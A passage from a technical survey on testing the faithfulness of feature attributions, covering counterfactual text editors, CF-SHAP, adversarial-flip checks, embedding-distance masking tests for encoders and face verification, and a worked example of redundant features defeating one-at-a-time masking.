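The test may also favor the gradient norm, because an editor can change the answer by replacing a word that contributed little to it. In "the film was good", "was" contributes little to a positive answer, but changing it to "wasn't" would reverse that answer. The gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to a change in a token, which is close to what this test rewards. SHAP and Integrated Gradients instead measure how much the original token contributed relative to a baseline.

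The protocol solved much of the problem of strange inputs. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted a text as out of distribution if the model found it less likely than 99 percent of the original sentences. For the off-the-shelf model, with tokens chosen by gradient norm, 94.8 percent of texts with mask placeholders and 19.9 percent of texts with deleted tokens were out of distribution, compared with between 1.4 and 8.3 percent of edited texts. For the fine-tuned model, the figure was below 4 percent on these sentences whatever replaced the tokens. The researchers explain that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to odd wording, so the low figure doesn't mean the placeholders are natural.

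The rankings of attribution methods from the three editors were also similar for both models, whereas the rankings from placeholders and deletion agreed poorly for the off-the-shelf model. The editors' agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three were trained on the same task with the same kind of examples, so they could share a bias.

### CF-SHAP

SHAP can be brought closer to the question that the reversed test asks. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, do this by changing the background data, usually a sample of the training set that stays the same for every input. Their method, CF-SHAP, uses inputs that resemble the one being explained but receive the other answer:

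$$v(S)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim \mathcal D(f,x)}\big[f(x_S,\,x'_{F\setminus S})\big]$$

The background distribution $\mathcal D(f,x)$ now depends on $x$. In the experiments, it consisted of the 100 nearest training examples with a different prediction. The rest of the Shapley calculation stays the same.

CF-SHAP compares a refused applicant with similar people who were accepted, rather than with applicants in general as ordinary SHAP does. Suppose the invented applicant, who scores 1.5, has two accepted neighbours, one without the missed payment and one without the debt. Both have long employment and score −0.5. CF-SHAP gives the missed payment and the debt 1 each, and gives long employment 0 because the accepted neighbours have it too. Long employment had −0.5 against a baseline with none of the three properties.

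The neighbours can also affect the ranking. If three of four neighbours lacked the missed payment and the fourth lacked the debt, the attributions would be 1.5 and 0.5, even though the model treats the two features identically. CF-SHAP attributions therefore depend on the local population as well as the model.

A Shapley value doesn't show whether to raise or lower a feature, so CF-SHAP gives each feature a direction, from the applicant's value towards the neighbours' average. To score an explanation's "counterfactual-ability", Albini and colleagues imagine an applicant who changes only the top few features that counted against them, in the suggested directions. They measure how far the applicant has to move before the model's answer changes. They measure this distance in quantiles of the training data, so moving from the median income to the 60th percentile counts as 0.1. A shorter distance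 gives a better score.

CF-SHAP beat SHAP with three fixed backgrounds on two loan datasets and one on wine quality, and its lead tended to grow with the number of features the applicant could change. But the comparison doesn't isolate the attributions, because CF-SHAP also supplied directions tailored to each applicant, while the other methods used one direction per feature for everybody, based on the feature's correlation with the label. If some applicants needed to raise a feature and others to lower it, CF-SHAP would have an advantage even if it ranked the features the same way. Running ordinary SHAP with CF-SHAP's directions would separate the effect of the attributions from that of the directions.

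### Generators that succeed with any features

A capable generator may change the answer no matter which words the attribution marks as important. *FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) used attributions to guide large language models in writing counterfactual texts. It computed the most important words for a BERT classifier with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME or SHAP, and put these words in the prompt. It also gave the generator worked examples, after checking that each one changed BERT's answer.

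Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between the faithfulness of the attributions and the quality of the resulting texts. On news articles, the four methods ranked in the same order by sufficiency, one of the faithfulness measures, as by text quality. But with only four methods, a random order has a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly. Three faithfulness measures and two datasets give at least six chances for a match, so the probability of at least one by luck would be about 23 percent if the six were independent.

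Some of their results support the opposite conclusion. The table covers news articles rewritten by Qwen2.5-72B, the largest generator. An edit size of 1 means the number of word edits equals the number of words in the original.

| Attribution method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Answers changed | Edit size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.12 | 77% | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 42% | 0.33 |
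| LIME | 0.53 | 45% | 0.35 |
| SHAP | 0.53 | 39% | 0.34 |

The gradient, the least faithful attribution, changed the most answers, apparently because the generator rewrote almost the whole article. Ge and colleagues would divide the share of answers changed by the edit size, which puts the gradient last, at 0.78, against 1.15 to 1.29 for the others. Ignoring edit size can therefore reverse the conclusion.

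A more basic problem is that the attributions explain BERT, but the final flip rates measure how often the generator classified its own new text differently. A flip may not have changed BERT's answer. The result may show only that words useful to one classifier tend to be useful to another. On film reviews, leaving out the words the attributions highlighted lowered the flip rate by at most 2.5 points, so the generator hardly needed them.

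Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) ran a better control in *iFlip*. Their generator rewrites a text repeatedly until a BERT classifier changes its answer or the attempts run out, so the attributions explain the same model whose answer the rewrites are meant to change. They compared rewriting without feedback to rewriting with a list of words to target. The table shows the share of answers changed with OLMo2-7B as the generator. For SNLI, the sentence-pair task, the generator rewrites only the first sentence.

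| Words given to the generator | Film reviews | News articles | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% |
| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% |
| Lowest SHAP attribution | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.2% |
| Highest SHAP attribution | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% |

On film reviews, the choice of which words to target made no visible difference. On SNLI, targeting random words worked better than targeting the words SHAP ranked highest. Across the attribution methods, targeting the highest-ranked instead of the lowest-ranked words raised the flip rate by only 1.09 percent on average, but it reduced the amount of editing by 11 percent. The attributions therefore carried some information, which showed mainly in the amount of editing needed.

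Every reversed test therefore needs to repeat the search on random features and on the lowest-ranked ones, with the same number of attempts. This shows how much less editing is needed when the attribution selects the features. In the Gemma experiment, selecting tokens by gradient norm required 11.1 percentage points less masking than selecting them at random. Testing a second generator also helps, because the choice of generator affects the results even when no attribution is used. When tokens were chosen at random in longer film reviews, the smaller Pythia changed 30 percent of the off-the-shelf Gemma's answers and GPT-J changed 55.5 percent.

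### Edits outside the chosen features

The iFlip experiments also suggest why the choice of words mattered so little. The generators often rephrased whole sentences instead of changing only the words they were given. If the attribution selects "dreadful" and the generator replaces that word but also rewrites the ending, we can't tell which edit changed the answer.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's protocol is less prone to this problem because their editor was trained to restore texts with gaps. But the editor still writes out the whole text, so it can change tokens that were never masked, and their score counts the tokens masked rather than the tokens changed.

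*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) contains a procedure that can measure such spillover. It aligns the original text with the edited one using the fewest possible replacements, deletions and insertions, then counts how many fall inside passages that people had marked as evidence. Human marks make this a measure of plausibility. If the tester uses the attribution's chosen words instead, the same calculation gives the share of edits that stayed in place:

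$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{edits inside the chosen features}}{\text{all edits}}$$

A tester can discard texts with low precision, or restore the original words outside the chosen positions and run the model again. If the answer changes back, the flip depended on the extra edits. The restored text may be ungrammatical, so the tester can instead have the generator try again to produce a fluent one. For images and tables, the tester can copy back every unselected pixel or column.

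### Flips that do not carry over to another model

A small edit confined to the chosen features can still reveal almost nothing about them. Searching for the smallest edit that changes the answer for an image tends to find adversarial edits, faint patterns that don't alter anything a person would recognise. An attribution could then score well for pointing to places where tiny changes easily alter the network's answer.

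Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, check for this with a second network. They train it to imitate the original, starting from different random weights, and run both on the edited images. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful flips that also change the copy's answer:

$$\text{NA}=\frac{\text{flips that also occur in the copy}}{\text{flips in the original model}}$$

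An edit that exploits a quirk of one model's weights should fail on a model with different weights, while removing a smile should work on both. The methods tested this way generate label-changing images without using an attribution, but the check applies to any edited image. The table covers a smile classifier trained on photographs with an added copyright tag that was correlated with smiling.

| Method | Answers changed | Non-adversarial rate | Changed in both models |
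| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.5% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19.0% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% |

DiME changed more than twice as many answers as ACE, but fewer of its edits worked on both networks. All four methods use a diffusion model to keep their images realistic, so a realistic generator doesn't rule out adversarial edits, though it does help prevent them. On a dataset of simple squares, removing the diffusion model from SCE, the researchers' own method, lowered its non-adversarial rate from 96.1 to 41.4 percent.

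SCE has an advantage in this comparison because it searches for edits using a smoothed imitation of the classifier, and the check uses another imitation. Edits that change the first imitation's answer are more likely to change the second's.

The non-adversarial rate can mislead in both directions. If the original network relies on a quirk that the copy didn't learn, editing that feature won't change the copy's answer, even if the attribution that selected it was faithful. A low rate is therefore a reason to inspect the edits, not proof that the attribution is wrong. A high rate doesn't prove that the edits are meaningful either, because some adversarial patterns work on many networks. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) found that SCE had a non-adversarial rate of 96.5 percent on a classifier of blond hair, yet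 often painted masks and textures onto the faces.

They give more weight to whether the edited images can repair a classifier. They take images in which only an irrelevant feature changed, add them to the training data with their original labels, retrain, and measure accuracy on real photographs where that feature no longer predicts the label. Their newer method, DiDAE, had a lower non-adversarial rate than SCE on blond hair (82.7 percent) but removed 35.5 percent of the classifier's errors, against 23.4 percent for a single run of SCE. Retraining evaluates the images as a set, so it doesn't show whether any one of them is valid. For an attribution test, a simpler precaution is to compute the non-adversarial rate separately for edits at high-ranked, low-ranked and random features, and to look at a random sample of each.

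## Measuring the effect as a distance shift in embedding space

Many models are encoders, which turn an input such as a photograph, a sentence or a heartbeat recording into an embedding that other software uses for search, clustering or matching. An encoder outputs no answer or class score, so the tester measures how far each edit to the input moves the embedding instead of counting changed answers.

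Attribution methods such as SHAP explain one number at a time, but Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* that an embedding has no obvious number to explain. A cancer model may output the probability of death with treatment, which its users understand, but the 40th coordinate of an embedding usually has no such meaning.

Some encoders are designed so that each coordinate follows one property of the image, such as an object's position. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 of these on handwritten digits and another 120 on simple shapes, then computed a separate attribution map for each coordinate, but the maps were hard to interpret. Strengthening the separation between coordinates made their maps slightly less alike on the digits (rank correlation −0.15) but more alike on the shapes (0.43). One likely reason is that a shape's position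 and size can both be read from its edges.

Embeddings can also show changes that barely affect a class probability. If a two-class model scores "cat" 10 points above "dog", the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 99.995 percent. An edit that cuts the lead to 7 points lowers the probability only to 99.91 percent. The scores before the softmax also show this drop, so this saturation is mainly a reason to avoid probabilities. But a single class score can miss changes that affect other classes, or other software that uses the same embedding.

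### Two measures and a test

Let $z$ be the embedding of the original input, $z'$ the embedding of the edited input, and $r$ the embedding of a fixed reference, such as a second photograph. The tester can measure the distance from the original, or the change in distance to the reference:

$$S=d(z,z'),\qquad \Delta_r=d(z',r)-d(z,r)$$

$S$ is never negative. $\Delta_r$ is positive if the edit moved the input away from the reference and negative if it moved the input closer. With Euclidean distance, $|\Delta_r|$ can't exceed $S$, but it can be much smaller, because an embedding can move a long way around the reference while staying the same distance from it.

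To test an attribution, the tester takes the shift from masking the highest-ranked features and subtracts the shift from masking an equal area of the lowest-ranked ones:

$$T=S_{\text{high}}-S_{\text{low}}$$

A faithful attribution of the embedding should make $T$ positive. The masks must have equal areas because a larger mask usually moves the embedding further, whatever it covers. The tester computes the same difference for many pairs of random masks with the same area and patch size. These differences average zero, and the share at least as large as $T$ measures how easily chance could produce the result.

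It also helps to compare each shift separately with the shifts from random masks. If the low-ranked features are all empty background, $T$ can be positive even though masking the high-ranked features moves the embedding no more than masking random ones does.

### What a distance can miss

In a simple example, a model embeds an input as $(3,4)$ and its classifier reads only the first coordinate, so the class score is 3. An attribution for this class correctly ranks one feature high and another low. Masking the high-ranked feature changes the embedding to $(1,4)$, and masking the low-ranked one gives $(3,0)$. The last row of the table shows a third edit, which doubles the embedding.

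| Edit | Embedding | Class score | Euclidean shift | Cosine distance from the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (3, 4) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask the high-ranked feature | (1, 4) | 1 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Mask the low-ranked feature | (3, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Double the embedding | (6, 8) | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The attribution describes the classifier correctly but fails the distance test. $T$ is −2 with Euclidean distance and −0.32 with cosine distance, because the low-ranked feature controls a coordinate that the classifier ignores. Doubling the embedding doubles the class score but causes no cosine shift.

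In general, a linear classifier computes $s=w\cdot z+b$, where $w$ holds the weights for the class and $b$ is a constant. The constant cancels when the scores before and after an edit are subtracted:

$$\Delta s=w\cdot(z'-z)$$

The change in score is therefore the weights times the shift. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it has an upper limit:

$$|\Delta s|\le\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert z'-z\rVert$$

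A small Euclidean shift in the embedding can change the score only slightly, relative to the length of $w$. So if masking the low-ranked features barely moves the embedding, the classifier can't have depended much on what the mask removed. A large shift may leave the score unchanged, since it may be perpendicular to $w$, as it is when the low-ranked feature is masked. So if masking the high-ranked features moves the embedding a long way, we can't tell from the distance alone whether the classifier responded.

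When an embedding has many coordinates, a large shift can change the class score very little. If an embedding with 1,024 coordinates shifts in a random direction, on average only 1/1,024 of the squared shift lies along the class's weight vector $w$. Real shifts aren't random, because training adapts the embedding to the classifier, but they need not align with any one class's weight vector.

Cosine distance gives no such guarantee unless the length of the embedding is fixed. If the model rescales every embedding to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, and the limit becomes

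$$|\Delta s|\le\lVert w\rVert\sqrt{2\,d_{\text{cosine}}(z,z')}$$

The square root makes this limit loose for small distances. A cosine distance of 0.0001 allows the score to change by up to 1.4 percent of the length of $w$.

### Attributing the embedding itself

Crabbé and van der Schaar built a number that attribution methods can explain without any labels. For an encoder $f$ and an input $x$, they define

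$$g_x(\tilde x)=f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x)$$

where $\tilde x$ is any edited version of $x$. The original embedding stays fixed, and $g_x$ records how strongly the edited embedding points in the same direction. SHAP or Integrated Gradients can then treat $g_x$ like a class score. If the method's attributions normally add up to the output minus a baseline, they now add up to $\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$ minus a baseline.

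For the embedding $(3,4)$, $g_x$ starts at 25. It falls to 19 when the tester masks the feature that matters to the classifier, and to 9 when the tester masks the other one. A label-free attribution would therefore rank the two features in the opposite order from the classifier, and both rankings would be correct, the first for the embedding and the second for the class score. A Grad-CAM map for a class score can look unfaithful when tested by the full embedding shift, because the map explains only that score and not the whole embedding.

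$g_x$ can also stay the same when the embedding shifts. If an edit moved the embedding from $(3,4)$ to $(7,1)$, a distance of 5, $g_x$ would still be 25.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested label-free attributions on three encoders. The first was trained to remove noise from handwritten digits, the second to reconstruct heartbeat recordings, and the third, using a method called SimCLR, to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same photograph. For each test input, they replaced a growing number of the highest-ranked features with baseline values and measured how far the embedding moved from the original in Euclidean distance.

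The shift rose steeply over the first few masked features and then more slowly. It was clearly larger than the shift from masking random features, and Integrated Gradients produced the largest shifts on all three encoders. This is good evidence that the top of the ranking contains features that matter to the embedding. The experiment didn't test masking the lowest-ranked features first, so it provides little evidence about the bottom of the ranking. The paper uses the same symbol for the Integrated Gradients baseline and for the values that replace masked features. If these are the same values, Integrated Gradients may have had an advantage.

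Which input features move an embedding depends on how the encoder was trained. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the attribution maps of encoders trained to reconstruct digits, remove noise from them, fill in their missing parts or classify them. For each pair of encoders, the average correlation between the maps was only 0.31 to 0.44.

In *Explaining Representation Learning with Perceptual Components*, Yarici, Kokilepersaud and colleagues (2024) looked at which properties of an image matter. They removed colour by turning random patches grey, removed texture by blurring patches of a grey image while keeping the edges sharp, and tested shape by masking an outline drawing. After each edit, they measured the cosine similarity to the unedited version, using 8,000 masks per image. They scored how well the map for each property matched a map made by ordinary masking.

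| Training of the encoder | Colour | Shape | Texture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With class labels | 0.414 | 0.350 | 0.261 |
| SimCLR | 0.309 | 0.557 | 0.239 |
| VICReg | 0.489 | 0.770 | 0.477 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.470 | 0.803 | 0.490 |

SimCLR's lower colour score makes sense, because its training alters a photograph's colours and rewards the encoder for giving the same embedding. In a distance test, a grey fill that keeps an object's outline may therefore barely shift the embedding from such an encoder, even if the object is important. Comparisons between rows are less certain, because the score multiplies two maps pixel by pixel and adds up the products. An encoder whose maps have larger values can therefore score higher on everything, as VICReg and Barlow Twins do here.

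### Distance Explainer

Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, attribute the distance between an input and a reference. Their method adapts RISE, the attribution method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside the deletion and insertion scores:

1. Compute the embedding of the reference, which stays unmasked.
2. Cover the other image with a random mask that hides about half of it, and measure the cosine distance from its new embedding to the reference. Repeat this with 1,000 masks.
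3. Rank the masks by distance.
4. Average the tenth of the masks with the largest distances and the tenth with the smallest, and subtract one average from the other.

The result is a signed map of which regions bring the image closer to the reference and which push it away. When the image was a photograph of a bee and the reference was a fly, the wings brought the two closer and the bee's stripes pushed them apart.

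RISE weights each mask by the class probability it produces. Meijer and Bos first tried weighting by distance, but the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001, so all the masks had nearly the same weight. Amplifying the differences required a new setting for each image and made a handful of masks dominate the map. Ranking the masks by distance solved the problem, but it orders them even if the differences are pure noise.

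Repeating the procedure with new random masks shows how much noise remains. For the bee and the fly, the standard deviation of each pixel's value between runs was 0.139 with 100 masks, 0.064 with 500 and 0.031 with 2,000, almost exactly the decline expected from averaging independent samples.

Meijer and Bos then deleted pixels from the bee photograph in three orders and plotted $\Delta_r$, the change in cosine distance to the fly. Deleting the least fly-like pixels first brought the bee much closer to the fly, as the map predicted. Deleting the most fly-like pixels first had only a small effect, similar to that of random deletion, although the map predicted that it would move the bee away from the fly. They suggest that the model was already confident the picture showed a bee, so losing a few fly-like pixels made little difference.

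The choice of layer probably explains this. For pairs of images, Meijer and Bos used a classifier's 1,000 class probabilities as the embedding. Probabilities can't be negative, so the cosine distance between two such vectors can't exceed 1. The vectors for a confident "bee" prediction and a confident "fly" prediction are already close to that limit, so they can hardly move further apart. An embedding from before the softmax would leave more room for the distance to rise or fall. The published curves also cover only one pair of images, so they illustrate the method but can't show how often its maps are faithful.

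Mask size can also change the explanation. Meijer and Bos compared a photograph of a car with the caption "a bicycle", using CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same embedding space. When the masks left 1 to 10 percent of the car visible, the map highlighted the wheels, perhaps because isolated wheels could belong to a bicycle. When the masks left 20 to 90 percent visible, it highlighted the body of the car. Researchers using a distance test should therefore report results for several mask sizes.

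### Face verification

In face verification, the distance to a reference is the model's output. The system declares a match if the cosine similarity of the two photographs' embeddings exceeds a threshold. With embeddings of length 1, the similarity is $r\cdot z$, so the reference plays the same role as the weights $w$ of a classifier. A shift that leaves the similarity unchanged can't affect the decision.

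Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, scored an attribution by the share of pixels needed to change the decision. For deletion, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the image's mean value until the similarity fell below the threshold. For insertion, they started from a plain image and restored the highest-ranked pixels until the similarity rose above it. Lower is better for both scores, unlike the usual insertion score, for which higher is better.

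They tried this on 50 sets of faces with S-RISE, their version of RISE. Maps made from 1,000 random masks needed 21 percent of the pixels for deletion and 14 percent for insertion. Maps made from only 10 masks needed 45 and 36 percent. They reported no random baseline, but the 10-mask maps are noisy enough to give a rough idea of how a poor ranking scores.

In *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) instead masked the same share of pixels in every image of a dataset and measured the accuracy of the system's decisions. They plotted accuracy against the share masked and took the area under the curve. The table shows some of their results for matching pairs from LFW, a standard collection of face photographs. CorrRISE is their own method, and xFace is another method based on masking.

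| Attribution method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 50.0% | 68.9% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.1% | 72.6% |
| RISE | 34.5% | 82.8% |
| xFace | 25.5% | 87.1% |
| CorrRISE | 23.4% | 87.2% |

Lu and colleagues applied Grad-CAM by taking the gradient of the similarity instead of a class score. Grad-CAM ranked last of nine methods on all three datasets, which may be partly because of how face networks build their embeddings. A typical face network ends in a 7-by-7 grid of features and gives each cell its own weights, so an eye and a chin are weighted differently. Grad-CAM's averaging discards those differences, as it did in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network with an unused strip.

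CorrRISE, the best method for matching pairs, was the worst of four for pairs of different people. For these pairs, the map should show what makes the faces dissimilar, and removing those regions should make the system declare a false match. On LFW, CorrRISE's deletion score was 79.6 percent, compared with 45.0 percent for FGGB, a gradient-based method (lower is better). A good score for explaining similarity therefore doesn't guarantee a good score for explaining dissimilarity.

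Accuracy is also coarser than distance. If the threshold is 0.3, an edit that lowers a pair's similarity from 0.9 to 0.4 doesn't change accuracy.

*Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) measures the areas under the similarity curves themselves and includes a random baseline. Its model, RRFNet, divides each face into patches, computes an embedding for each patch and averages them. The similarity of two faces is then a sum of patch similarities, which serve as the attribution without a separate method. The table shows the results for matching pairs from LFW. The first three rows are for explanations of ArcFace, a widely used face-recognition network. The last column is insertion minus deletion.

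| Network and attribution | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArcFace, random | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.000 |
| ArcFace, xSSAB | 0.660 | 0.481 | 0.179 |
| ArcFace, xFace | 0.787 | 0.282 | 0.505 |
| RRFNet with 56-pixel patches | 0.819 | 0.223 | 0.596 |
| RRFNet with 28-pixel patches | 0.822 | 0.199 | 0.623 |

Random rankings earned the same area for insertion and deletion, so the difference does measure the area between the high-first and low-first curves here.

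xSSAB, which traces the similarity back through the network's gradients, clearly beat the random baseline on deletion but not on insertion. On another dataset, with faces in profile, its insertion score was slightly below random (0.588 against 0.601). It seems to find pixels that the network needs but that aren't enough by themselves. Its maps also tend to be sparse, and a few scattered pixels on a plain background don't look much like a face. In the accuracy test by Lu and colleagues, xSSAB did fairly well on insertion, but they blurred every map before ranking its pixels, which would help a sparse one.

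The comparison between RRFNet and xFace is harder to interpret because both the network and the attribution differ. RRFNet's patches also leave out the four corners of the image, which make up a quarter of its area. If the map ranks the corners last, as it should, the similarity reaches its maximum once three quarters of the pixels are restored, and it stays there for the rest of the insertion curve because the corners don't affect the network's output. Running xFace on RRFNet would show how much of RRFNet's lead comes from the attribution.

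Such a test should mask only one of the two faces. Lu and colleagues did this when they computed their maps, because a network can wrongly match two unrelated faces if both are masked. The embeddings may become similar because both images contain the same blank patches.

### Masks of unequal size in medical images

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) masked images by anatomy instead of by attribution. They trained one network to detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina and another to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, a small bright area where the nerve leaves the eye. The researchers removed either the disc or everything else from the retinal photographs, and either the lungs or everything else from the X-rays. They measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the full and masked images.

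| What remains of the image | Retina | Chest X-ray |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything except the disc or lungs | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Everything except a box around them | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Only the disc or lungs | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Only a box around them | 0.68 | 0.89 |

The classification results suggest that the optic disc matters to the glaucoma network, although these distances suggest that it hardly does. The researchers also trained separate networks on each kind of masked image and measured how often they ranked an eye with glaucoma above a healthy one, where 0.5 is chance. Networks trained on only the disc scored 0.78, and those trained on everything else scored 0.58. The 0.78 may be too high because the size of the mask revealed the size of the disc, but 0.58 is low enough to suggest that little useful evidence lies outside the disc.

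Sourget and colleagues suspect that the embeddings stayed close because the full image and the image without the disc share most of their pixels. The network's structure supports this, because its embedding is an average over all locations in the image. Removing a small region changes only a few of the averaged values, while hiding everything except the disc changes nearly all of them. The distances may therefore reflect little besides the large difference in area between the two masks. Comparing the disc with random patches of the same size would have been a fairer test.

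On the chest X-rays, the distances and the classifications agreed. The embeddings of images without the lungs stayed closer to the originals than those of images with only the lungs, and the network also classified all five conditions better from the images without the lungs. This suggests that the network relied on evidence outside the lungs. A radiology resident shown X-rays without the lungs recognised only 2 of 35 cases. Only the classification results could show that the distances were informative for the X-rays but misleading for the retinas.

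### Removing whole objects from a scene

*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* applies a distance test to vision-language models, which describe images in words. Many of these models are available only as online services, so outsiders can't see their embeddings. The study measures the shift in their descriptions instead. For each of 307 photographs, an image generator removed one object at a time, producing 1,306 edited scenes. Each of 19 models then described every scene in one sentence, five times over. A separate language model turned the sentences into embeddings, and the importance of object $o$ is

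$$1-\frac{1}{25}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\cos(e_j,e'_k)$$

where $e_j$ are the embeddings of the five descriptions of the original scene and $e'_k$ those of the five descriptions without the object.

The distance shift isn't zero even if the object is irrelevant, because a model rarely describes the same picture in the same words twice. The wording of the original descriptions affects the values for every object in a scene, so the ranking of objects within one scene is more trustworthy than the raw values. Comparing the original descriptions with a second set for the same picture would show how large the shift is without any edit.

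The researchers mainly compared the models with people. They collected 16,603 descriptions and found the object in each scene whose removal changed people's descriptions most. Two groups of people agreed on that object in 73 percent of scenes, while the models agreed with people in 57 to 65 percent. The shifts in the models' descriptions also depended more on the size of the removed object than the shifts in people's did.

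The image generator could have caused this result, so the researchers repeated the experiment with MAT, an older inpainting model of a different type. The gap between models and people remained, and the models were still more sensitive to size. The researchers also replaced the language model that computed the embeddings with two others. The objects' scores kept almost the same order, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98.

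These checks make it unlikely that one generator or one embedding model caused the findings. However, both inpainting models used the same masks, so any flaw in the masks would affect both. Edits can also change parts of the image outside the mask. For example, when the generator removed a television, it also removed the pink glow on the wall behind it. The researchers measured these outside changes and found that they were only weakly related to the size of the removed object.

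For one open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the ranking of objects by distance shift was negatively correlated, on average, with the rankings from three kinds of attribution map. The average Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, was −0.30 for Grad-CAM, −0.24 for a variant of Grad-CAM and −0.34 for raw attention.

Random rankings would give an average correlation of zero, and with 307 scenes of three to six objects, the average would rarely differ from zero by more than 0.06 by chance. So the maps tended to rank the objects backwards. The researchers describe the maps as cluttered, sparse or focused on irrelevant places, but clutter should produce a correlation closer to zero, not a negative one. Part of the problem may be how they condensed the maps. A model produces one map for every word it writes, and they kept the highest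 value at each location across all the words, then the highest value within each object. A single stray pixel in the map for a minor word could therefore decide an object's rank. The result is stronger evidence against maps condensed in this way than against Grad-CAM for a single output.

### Choosing the layer, metric and reference

The last layer before the classifier is usually the most useful place to measure the shift when testing whether an attribution explains a class score, because the limit on $\Delta s$ applies exactly there. At earlier layers, the rest of the network can amplify a small shift or cancel a large one. After the softmax, saturation can hide the shift.

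Euclidean distance suits a classifier that uses the length of the embedding, and cosine distance suits a system that ignores it, such as face verification. Meijer and Bos preferred cosine distance for class probabilities partly because Euclidean distances between uncertain predictions are small even if the predictions have little in common. The distances are small because the vectors are short. The length of a vector of 1,000 probabilities falls from 1 when the model is certain to about 0.03 when all classes are equally likely.

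Neither metric adjusts for the scale of each coordinate. Rotating the whole embedding space doesn't change distances, and Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that it doesn't change their attributions either. This invariance is useful because the order and direction of the coordinates are arbitrary. But stretching one coordinate does change distances. If the second coordinate in the $(3,4)$ example were ten times as large, masking the low-ranked feature would shift the embedding by 40 instead of 4, and the class score would still be 3. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation over ordinary inputs prevents one coordinate from dominating just because of its units.

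A reference makes the question more specific, and the answer depends on which reference the tester picks. In a photograph of a dog and a car, Distance Explainer highlighted the car when the reference was a car and the dog when the reference was a dog. COCOA, which Yarici and colleagues describe, explains why an input resembles one group of references more than another. Choosing the references before seeing any attribution maps prevents the tester from keeping only the references that make an attribution look good.

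When the classifier is known, the tester can measure only the part of the shift that affects it. If the rows of the matrix $W$ are the weights of the classes, the changes in all the class scores are

$$\Delta s=W(z'-z)$$

and the length of this vector can replace the distance. In the two-coordinate example, it is 2 for the high-ranked feature and 0 for the low-ranked one, so the faithful attribution passes. To study the choice between classes $a$ and $b$, the tester can project the shift onto $w_a-w_b$, which removes changes that raise or lower both scores equally. For a single class, the projection is just the change in score divided by the length of $w$, so it adds nothing to an ordinary masking test. It is more useful when one encoder serves several classifiers, because their weights can all go into $W$.

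An encoder without a fixed task has no $W$. The full distance is then a reasonable measure of how much the embedding changed, but it shouldn't replace a measurement of the effect on a later use. When there is an output, the tester should report its change alongside the distance. The retina study shows how much the two can differ, and the model's internal computation can change even when the output doesn't.

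Random masks provide a scale for judging the distances. Suppose random masks of a given size shift an embedding by 0.00005 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.00002. A shift of 0.00012 from masking the high-ranked features would be 3.5 standard deviations above the average, although it looks negligible. If the standard deviation were 0.0002, the same shift would be only 0.35 standard deviations above the average, well within the range of random masks. As in other masking tests, the random masks need the same fill and patch shape as the masks over the high-ranked features. They also have to be drawn separately for each image, because the same mask can shift one image's embedding much further than another's.

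## When the effect and the attribution come apart

Realistic replacement values and a suitable distance measure remove some of the errors in masking tests. A test can still reject a correct attribution or accept a poor one, because the effect of masking a feature depends on which other features remain.

### Two features that carry the same evidence

Take a model with the score

$$0.1+0.6\max(a,b)+0.2c$$

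and an input where all three features are 1, so the score is 0.9. Masking sets a feature to 0, and suppose zeros are perfectly ordinary inputs for this model. Against a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 0.3 for $a$, 0.3 for $b$ and 0.2 for $c$. Whichever of $a$ and $b$ comes first in the random order adds 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.3.

| Features masked | Score | Fall |
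| --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ or $b$ alone | 0.9 | 0 |
| $c$ alone | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| $c$ and either of the others | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A tester who masks one feature at a time will reject the Shapley values, because masking $a$ changes nothing while masking the lowest-ranked feature causes a fall of 0.2. A leave-one-out attribution, which scores each feature by the fall when it alone is masked, passes this test but gives $a$ and $b$ zero, even though together they account for three quarters of the total fall.

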